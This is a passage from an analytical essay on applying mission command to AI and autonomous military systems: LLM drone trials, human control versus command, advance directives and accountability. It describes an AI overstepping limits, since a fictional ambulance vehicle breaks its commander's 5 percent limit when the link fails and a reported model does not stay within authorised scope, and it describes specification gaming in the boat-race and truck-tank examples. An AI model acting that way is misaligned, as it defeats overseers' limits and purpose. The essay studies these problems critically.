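At least one model failed every attempt at the star and at the irrigation mission. The star was deliberately hard, because the planning tool sent drones to distant positions and made their paths more likely to cross. In the first mission, GPT-5.2 often got the drones to the right places but failed to land them all and switch off their motors. It succeeded every time without the planning tool, but success in those runs only required one drone to take off and land inside the area without any collisions, so they can't show that the tool did harm.

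The irrigation mission had an explicit rule to water the field if average humidity was at or below 57 percent or the temperature was at least 30 degrees. The models GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten but made the right decision in only four. One watered too often and the other too seldom. Random guessing would have done about as well, and so few runs leave a lot of uncertainty. But one line of ordinary code would apply this rule correctly every time.

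That suggests using the language model to interpret commands and keeping firm rules outside it. *SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on simulated swarms of 3, 10 and 30 drones. A language model turned commands such as "Form a circle" into positions, and a separate filter adjusted the drones' movements twenty times a second to keep them apart and inside a permitted area. The model placed the drones correctly for every shape tested. At the river, a filter like this could stop drones at the track whatever the language model had planned, but it couldn't assess whether the ford was a sensible place to go.

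A command can also be valid but useless. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue*, Lim, Khor and Ling (2025) tested small models that could run on local hardware, in simulation and on a real quadcopter. Three families of language model produced valid flight commands every time, yet the best combination of models completed only 40 percent of its missions. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) found that their system moved fairly easily from one kind of robot to another, but made mistakes in following instructions and was highly sensitive to their wording. Two commanders with the same intent might therefore get different behaviour if one wrote "watch" and the other "monitor".

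Language models have improved quickly since these trials, so the success rates are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. They are more useful for deciding what to measure, since counting only valid commands would have given three of Lim's model families perfect scores.

### What the order leaves out

The brigade commander's order to the captain didn't mention testing the depth of a ford, because the commander could rely on their common training. Older planning software had only the knowledge that programmers gave it. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including military manuals, and one might well suggest testing the depth without being told to. So machines can now bring some background knowledge to an order.

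The machines haven't spent a year practising crossings with the brigade's staff, and the commander can't use his own schooling to guess what he may safely leave out. He also can't judge them as he would a person. An officer who can plan a search for ten aircraft can certainly compare a temperature with a limit, but GPT-5.2 planned the search quite well and did the comparison badly. Implicit intent is useful only if each side knows roughly what the other will take for granted.

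Software may also follow the stated aim in a way that defeats the purpose behind it. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the program scored about 20 percent more than human players.

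The drones' objective has the same weakness, because it counts vehicles. Suppose a truck takes two minutes to cross the ford and a tank takes six. In the eight hours before dawn, 240 trucks or 80 tanks could cross. Software that also scheduled the queue would send only trucks, and the brigade would reach the enemy's road unable to block it. If the operator noticed and made each tank worth four trucks, 80 tanks would score 320, so the software would send only tanks, without fuel or ammunition. The captain would have known to send both without being told, but the operator needs to set minimum numbers of each or describe the force that can block a road.

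A badly stated objective creates what the economists call divergence, even though the software has no interest of its own. A captain's divergence is often easier to predict, since most people under shellfire want to get away from it. Software can depart from the commander's purpose in ways nobody would think of, which makes limits especially valuable, provided the software keeps to them. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI gave up the planned release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This suggests that even a leading developer can't yet count on disciplined initiative in its software.

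#### A back-brief from the software

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, treat confirmation briefs and back-briefs as part of how commanders keep meaningful control over an operation, and expect AI to change such practices. In an earlier paper, *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024), McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues imagined staff officers giving planning software objectives, corrections and limits in plain language, such as "approach from the opposite direction to avoid being seen". They also warned that attempts to introduce new technology often replace repetition, group discussion and restating ideas, although these slow human habits help a headquarters work towards one purpose.

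Software can easily restate an order, but Shattuck's experiment suggests that restating it is a weak check. "What if" questions are a better test, and the staff can ask software far more of them than a captain would tolerate. Before dusk, they could run the drone software through 300 simulated surprises. If it never crossed the track, they could be about 95 percent confident that it would cross in fewer than 1 percent of similar cases. They would have to repeat the test after every change to the software or the wording of the order. The result would also be weak evidence about surprises unlike the simulated ones, possibly including the missing bridge.

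Copies of the same software can share a way of choosing more completely than officers can. McDowell and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional major whose communications are jammed. His planning software predicts which plan other units' copies will recommend, so he can act with them without exchanging messages. The story is meant to stimulate ideas and reports no experiment. Such coordination is plausible when every copy has the same data, but the major's own software predicts that one distant battalion will not have the best plan among its options. The copies can also share an error, so if they all mistake mud for gravel, every unit will head for the same bad ford.

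### When to believe the machine

Even if the software has interpreted the order correctly, the operator must still decide whether to trust its estimate of the ford. Trust between people depends partly on their motives, but an operator mostly needs to know how often the machine is right. Calibrated reliance means depending on the machine as much as its reliability in the task warrants. Depending on it more than that is overreliance, and depending on it less is underuse.

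Suppose an aid uses drone images to judge whether vehicles can cross at a particular place. It is right 90 percent of the time at familiar sites, such as gravel fords in normal weather, and 60 percent of the time at unusual ones, such as a river in flood. The operator, looking at the same images, is right 75 percent of the time at both. The table shows how many of 100 judgements would be right.

| What the operator does | 80 familiar, 20 unusual | 50 of each | 20 familiar, 80 unusual |
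|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 84 | 75 | 66 |
| Never uses the aid | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Follows it only at familiar sites | 87 | 82.5 | 78 |

When most sites are familiar, ignoring the aid means 12 fewer correct answers and following it blindly means only 3 fewer, so underuse is the worse mistake. Blindly following it becomes the worse mistake when most sites are unusual. An operator who learned to trust the aid in peacetime exercises could easily keep that habit in a war, where shelling, floods and a deceptive enemy make unusual sites more common.

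The best policy also depends on recognising which sites are unusual. If the operator gets this right 80 percent of the time, the total in the first column falls from 87 to 84, the same as with blind reliance. At 70 percent, the total is 82.5, so the person and the aid together do better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while results were more promising for creating content. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, perhaps because those people could also tell when to rely on it. All these experiments predate current AI systems,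 so they are now more useful for showing the pattern than for estimating its size.

Some newer field experiments are more encouraging, but they mostly concern creative work. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble real product development problems. Individuals with AI produced work as good as that of two-person teams without it. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral, in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), randomly assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements with another person or with an AI agent. People paired with AI produced more per worker and wrote better text, while pairs of people made better images. Neither experiment tested urgent decisions, such as judging within a minute whether a ford would hold a tank. Those decisions resemble the tasks in which human-AI combinations did worse.

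Operators also need feedback to judge how much to rely on an aid. An aid that is right 90 percent of the time at unusual sites would get four or more out of ten wrong only about 1 percent of the time, so four errors in ten would be enough to make an operator suspicious. But if one site in five is unusual, an operator will see ten only after about 50 judgements, and someone has to report how each one turned out. A brigade usually learns the truth only about the fords it tries to use, so it may never find out that the aid wrongly rejected a good one.

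### Teammate or tool

Armies and technology companies often call such systems teammates. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that this misleads users and designers. He argues that machines are not people, and that thinking of them as partners encourages designers to imitate humans instead of building powerful tools that leave people in charge. The word may also lead people to rely on the machines too much. Someone told that the drones are teammates could assume that they will notice an obvious danger, speak up about a foolish order or care whether the captain drowns.

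One reply is that the word "team" describes how the work fits together. In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues wrote that, to be a "team player", automation should be predictable, let people redirect it, and make its status and intentions clear to them. Twelve drones that change their own plan while the operator is talking to the brigade need these qualities, whereas a hammer, which does nothing until somebody picks it up, does not. Designers who think of the drones as a tool may leave out the reporting triggers. But Klein and his co-authors did not think that machines could fully enter into the agreement that people make when they join a team.

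McDowell and colleagues argue for "partnerships" between soldiers and AI, but they also expect the most capable systems to resemble an "alien" intelligence more than an animal one. An operator who took that expectation seriously would be careful about treating such a system as a partner. Both sides of the dispute want predictable machines that people can correct, so for many design decisions it makes little difference whether the machine is called a teammate or a tool. The name matters more in training, where it may affect what operators expect. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same software, calling it a teammate for one and a planning tool for the other, and counting how often each group accepts a bad crossing.

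## Human control or human command over machines

Someone must be accountable for what the brigade's drones do when they are out of contact. In the debate about autonomous weapons, people usually call for meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand what the system does and be able to intervene. Under a rival proposal, meaningful human command, a person would set the machine's purpose and limits and be accountable for the result without supervising each action. This disagreement resembles the older one over the captain's two orders, although a machine, unlike a human subordinate, cannot be court-martialed.

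### Meaningful human control

The idea arose from a fear that weapons might roam wide areas unsupervised for long periods. It has no agreed definition, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws four common elements from earlier surveys. The operator needs enough training, and clear enough information from the system, to make informed decisions. The operator also needs a way to redirect or stop the system, and enough time to understand the situation before deciding. The system must be well tested and behave predictably. A framework of accountability must cover it from design to retirement.

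Only the power to intervene depends on a working link. An army can train operators, test software and decide who is accountable before the drones take off. Supporters of the two proposals could therefore agree about most of this preparation and disagree mainly about whether the drones may continue after the link fails.

Even with a perfect communications link, a human may not have enough time to decide. Some armoured vehicles carry systems that shoot down incoming missiles. If a missile comes from 600 metres away at 200 metres a second, the crew has three seconds to see it, understand it and decide what to do. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, a Croatian review of an American paper with the same title, Viher (2020) accepts full autonomy in such cases because the threat is unmistakable and speed is essential. The crew still decides when to switch the system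 on, ideally when no friendly infantry are beside the vehicle.

A United Nations group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. Hepworth and colleagues report that the group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The newer phrase leaves more room for argument, since someone who sets a target area and walks away may claim that the context allowed nothing more. The group works by consensus and has a mandate to report to a conference of the treaty's members in 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter rules. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), an earlier chapter with the same main title, recounts that the committee called in 2021 for effective supervision, timely intervention and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

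American policy uses a different phrase. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) criticized the previous version for not clearly defining "appropriate", and the revision kept the word. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and could stop it.

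People apply definitions of autonomous weapons differently. The Israeli Harpy loiters over an area and attacks air defences. Michael, a US Air Force major, counts it as a lethal autonomous weapon already in service, but Hepworth and colleagues think it would be difficult to name a fully autonomous weapon that anyone has successfully deployed.

### Deciding in advance

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, points out that people struggle to supervise many machines at once, machines that act too fast to follow, and machines that do so little for so long that attention wanders. She proposes that commanders make their decisions beforehand, by signing an "advance control directive" for a machine that will be out of contact. She models this on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments to give or withhold once they are too ill to choose.

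Before signing, the commander and a team of legal, technical and operational experts would work through simulated missions at a human pace. If a system that defends a computer network makes 40 decisions in two seconds, reviewing them at three minutes each takes two hours. An underwater drone may meet only ten events worth discussing in a month, which the team can review in half an hour.

The directive would describe the machine, the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out and the law that applies. It would record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and distinguish the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised. It would also cover safety, the recovery of damaged machines and the records investigators will need.

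Devitt argues that a signature is worth little if the signer was badly informed. A care directive carries more weight when the patient understood the likely outcomes, and a commander who saw only part of the evidence can't bear full moral responsibility for what follows. Staff who hide failed tests to get a directive signed therefore undermine it.

She admits that much evidence suggests care directives, her medical model, fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. She thinks armies should take this seriously, but points out that they can limit what a machine does. The enemy's actions remain outside their control, though, and may be at least as hard to predict as the course of an illness.

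Although Devitt calls her proposal command, it has much in common with detailed command. She expects orders for machines to list many more options than orders for people, and to authorise particular decision paths. The machine couldn't withdraw from the agreement or depart from the authorised actions. In Shattuck and Woods's terms, such orders still specify a path, though one with many approved alternatives.

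### The casualty and the fallen tree

Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command instead. The commander gives the machine a purpose and limits, and the machine works out the method and may pass parts of the mission to other machines. They argue that constant supervision slows a force down and gives the enemy a radio link to attack, though their example is fictional.

A munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and needing surgery. Enemy air defences rule out air evacuation, so the commander sends him to hospital in a driverless ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the slowest is steep and well hidden, and the third runs partly under trees but may be blocked.

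The commander chooses the partly covered route and puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. It must also "notify me with a recommendation" if leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the expected travel time. The vehicle briefs the plan back and sets off.

The track is dusty, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 or 3 percent to the journey, and the commander accepts it. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, but the vehicle is in a radio dead zone and the message fails. It prepares a second message saying that it is going ahead, and takes the detour. The commander receives the news partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

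If the planned journey takes an hour, the 5 percent limit allows a delay of three minutes. The 7 percent detour adds 4 minutes 12 seconds, which exceeds the limit by 72 seconds. If the detour comes on top of a 3 percent slowdown, the total delay is six minutes, twice the limit. Hepworth and colleagues count the slowdown against the limit but don't make clear whether the detour figure includes it.

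### Initiative or breach

Hepworth and colleagues think the vehicle did what a good human subordinate would have done. The commander wanted to save the soldier, keep the vehicle hidden and avoid delay, and the detour served those aims better than staying beside a tree. The detour also fits the US Army's advice to the captain at the river about what to do when nobody answers his call. The commander had asked only to be notified, and the vehicle tried to notify him.

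But a commander who asks for a recommendation presumably means to make the decision. Hepworth and colleagues seem to agree, because they describe the 5 percent as an "allowable limit" and the detour as "originally unapproved". On that reading, the vehicle broke a limit to serve the purpose, as Kluck did when he crossed the Marne, and this was not disciplined initiative.

Whether the vehicle had the authority to leave the track depends on the order it had at that moment, not on the commander's later approval. By the time he gave that approval, turning back would also have taken time, and nothing had yet gone wrong. If friendly engineers had mined the detour that afternoon, the vehicle would have made the same choice on the same information, and the commander would now be explaining why it had exceeded the limit he had set.

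The main reason to ask the commander is that he might know something the vehicle doesn't. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that he knows of a danger on the detour that would kill the soldier. Going ahead without asking then lowers the soldier's chance of survival by two percentage points. Suppose also that driving back to find a signal and returning takes ten minutes. If that delay lowers the soldier's chance of survival by one point, the vehicle should go back and ask, but if it lowers it by five, the vehicle should go ahead. The soldier in the story is stable, which suggests that the delay would do him little harm, although driving back and forth could also expose him to attack.

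The rule behind the vehicle's behaviour is more worrying than the 72 seconds. The vehicle consults the commander while the radio link works and acts more independently when the link fails. An enemy who learned this could fell a tree across the route, jam the radio and mine the detour. The same trap could catch a human driver, but a driver might notice the saw marks, and the trap could work on every vehicle running the same software.

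The case for initiative is also easier to make because the vehicle is an ambulance. Hepworth and colleagues say that the intent to harm sets military robots apart from other robots, yet the vehicle in their story never has to use force. Suppose an armed drone had to consult its commander before any strike with more than a 5 percent chance of hitting civilians. If it found a target where the chance was 7 percent, lost its link and fired, few people would call that disciplined initiative. The limit on travel time was meant to help the soldier, so helping the soldier can be a reason to exceed it. But a limit that protects civilians restrains the mission for their sake, so the needs of the mission don't justify breaking it.

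### A better order

The commander could have prevented most of this argument by saying what the vehicle should do if it couldn't reach him.

| Order for a detour above 5 percent | What the vehicle does at the tree |
|---|---|
| Tell me | Sends a message and goes round |
| Get my approval | Waits, or drives back to find a signal |
| Get my approval, but if you can't reach me within two minutes, go round under cover if the total delay stays below 15 percent | Waits two minutes, then goes round |

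On an hour-long journey, 15 percent is nine minutes. The slowdown takes up to 1.8 minutes, the wait two and the detour 4.2, at most eight minutes in total, so the last order allows the vehicle to go. The order also requires the commander to think in advance about losing contact, which is reasonable when the route runs through woods.

The commander could also replace the 5 percent figure, which has no obvious connection with the soldier's condition, with a deadline. If the medic thinks the soldier must reach surgery within 75 minutes, the commander can give the vehicle that deadline and let it weigh dust, trees and waiting against it. Limits that must always hold, such as staying out of a minefield, belong in a separate list.

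Devitt's method might well have exposed the gap, because a team that simulated the journey several times would probably have lost radio contact at least once. Her directive would then have allowed the vehicle to take the detour only if someone had authorised that response in advance.

### Only humans command

Pigeau and McCann hold that only humans command. They would object to treating the vehicle as a commander's full subordinate, because it has authority but can't accept responsibility. Its human superior still has to accept responsibility for the results but has less authority over them. If the soldier had died on the detour, the commander would have had to answer for a route he didn't choose.

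A brigade commander who lets a captain choose a ford also gives up some authority and keeps the responsibility, and defenders of mission command don't think that makes him ineffectual, so this objection is incomplete. But the captain, unlike the vehicle, accepts responsibility too. His conscience and the prospect of facing an inquiry give him reasons to test the depth before sending anyone in. With the vehicle, the commander has to get that care from somewhere else.

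Bunker (2020), in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, calls mission command "solely meant for human-to-human C2" (command and control). He assesses whether each of the US Army's seven principles of mission command could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues later revised his answers.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
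| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |

Viher says that Bunker's partial answers apply to problems that are clearly defined mathematically, and that Bunker expected machines to do worse as situations became more complex. Bunker thought machines could not meet the requirement for trust at all, because trust is partly emotional and grows out of shared experience. His view of what machines can do is dated because he wrote when their best-known victories over people were in games such as chess, go and poker, but his point about trust doesn't depend on how capable machines are.

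Hepworth and colleagues base their more generous ratings partly on recent progress in AI and partly on a story they wrote. The vehicle in the story behaves as they wish, so it can illustrate what they mean by initiative but can't show that a real machine has it. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's part in shared understanding.

Both assessments are probably too generous about risk. A machine can calculate the chance that an enemy will spot it, but accepting a risk also means being willing to bear the consequences. In the story, the commander accepted the risk and the soldier bore it, while the vehicle had nothing to lose.

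Michael, who finished his study within days of Bunker's, thought the same seven principles suited autonomous weapons well because they keep the commander as the ultimate decision-maker. Bunker was less sure that the existing doctrine was adequate. According to AUSA, the US Army association that published his paper, he wanted "a full-on review" of how AI and autonomous systems would operate under that doctrine.

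Soldiers may also care whether humans or machines give the orders. Hepworth and colleagues report that Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow (2024) found US military cadets more willing to deploy in a "centaur" team, where humans directed machines, than in a "minotaur" team, where a machine directed the humans. A centaur has a human head on an animal's body, and a minotaur has the reverse. Willingness to deploy doesn't show how well a team would perform, and cadets are still in training, but an army that depends on its officers' goodwill can't ignore their preferences.

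It may be hard for a captain to tell which kind of team he is in. Suppose software works out the crossing timetable and a tired staff officer signs it without changing anything. A captain ordered to cross at 3:40 formally has a human superior, but his order in effect came from the software.

### Confidence and blame

Hepworth and colleagues accept that trust between a commander and a machine can't be mutual, and propose confidence instead. The army trains, evaluates and certifies the vehicle for a particular kind of mission, and commanders learn its limits in realistic exercises.

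The vehicle can't trust its commander, but this may matter less than it seems. A captain needs to believe that his commander will forgive an honest mistake because he has a career to protect, and the vehicle has none. For the same reason, a commander can't keep the vehicle reliable by threatening to withdraw his trust, as he could with the selfish captain in the repeated game, so its designers and testers have to make it reliable before it leaves.

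There is some evidence that confidence grows with use. Michael cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. The troops saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. This may be partly because people who already liked drones sought out more work with them. Human pilots also fly most drones remotely, so the survey is weaker evidence about trust in software.

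Familiarity can also mislead soldiers about a machine. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software makes it favour the familiar beacon he carries. The soldiers might think the vehicle had become attached to him, like a military dog. They would discover their mistake if he lost the beacon and the vehicle stopped following him.

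Accountability is harder to replace. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment, so there is no real gap in responsibility. They want accountability to rest with the military unit, through its existing rules and doctrine, rather than depend on one operator's ability to intervene. Devitt wants to tie actions in war to specific people because she thinks the legitimacy of those actions depends on it.

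Suppose the vehicle drives onto a mine during the detour. The commander may be at fault because his order didn't cover lost contact, or his staff may have known about the minefield and failed to update the map. The testers may have certified the vehicle without testing it with the radio off, or the developers may have written software that misclassifies warning signs as bushes.

Holding the unit accountable covers the commander and his staff but not the testers or developers, and it may leave nobody to blame because everyone was involved. Holding one commander accountable risks making him what Devitt, borrowing a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system he could barely influence. Devitt's directive reduces both dangers by dividing responsibility before the mission. The vehicle's log could then help investigators find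 out whose part went wrong, if nobody can alter it.

### Control exercised earlier

Testing, certification and built-in limits are forms of control because they keep action within set bounds. Australia's government described them that way in 2019, when it presented its "system of control" for autonomous weapons to the UN group. The system begins with law and design, and continues through testing, training, strategic guidance, the decision to deploy and permission to attack particular targets. Reviews follow any use of force. Much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command would fit on this list. Their proposal therefore removes less control than the change of name from control to command suggests, and moves much of it to the months before the operation.

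An army also shapes its captains in advance by schooling them, examining them and deciding how much to entrust to each. But a captain's education gives him reasons he can use to challenge his orders. He can tell the brigade commander that the bridge is no longer worth holding, or refuse to fire on a village, and then answer for his choice. Designers can build software that raises objections or refuses some commands, but the designers, testers and commander still have to answer for what it does.

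Whether the vehicle is under mission command depends on which part of the idea matters most. The commander states a purpose and limits, and the vehicle chooses a method nobody had listed, which fits the usual definition, at least until it exceeds a limit. He also trusts it in one sense, because he depends on choices that could kill his soldier and that he can't fully check. But the story gives no reason to think the vehicle shares his wish for the soldier to live. It heads for the hospital because of its design, its training and his order. If those lead it to act wrongly, he can't count on concern for the soldier to correct it.
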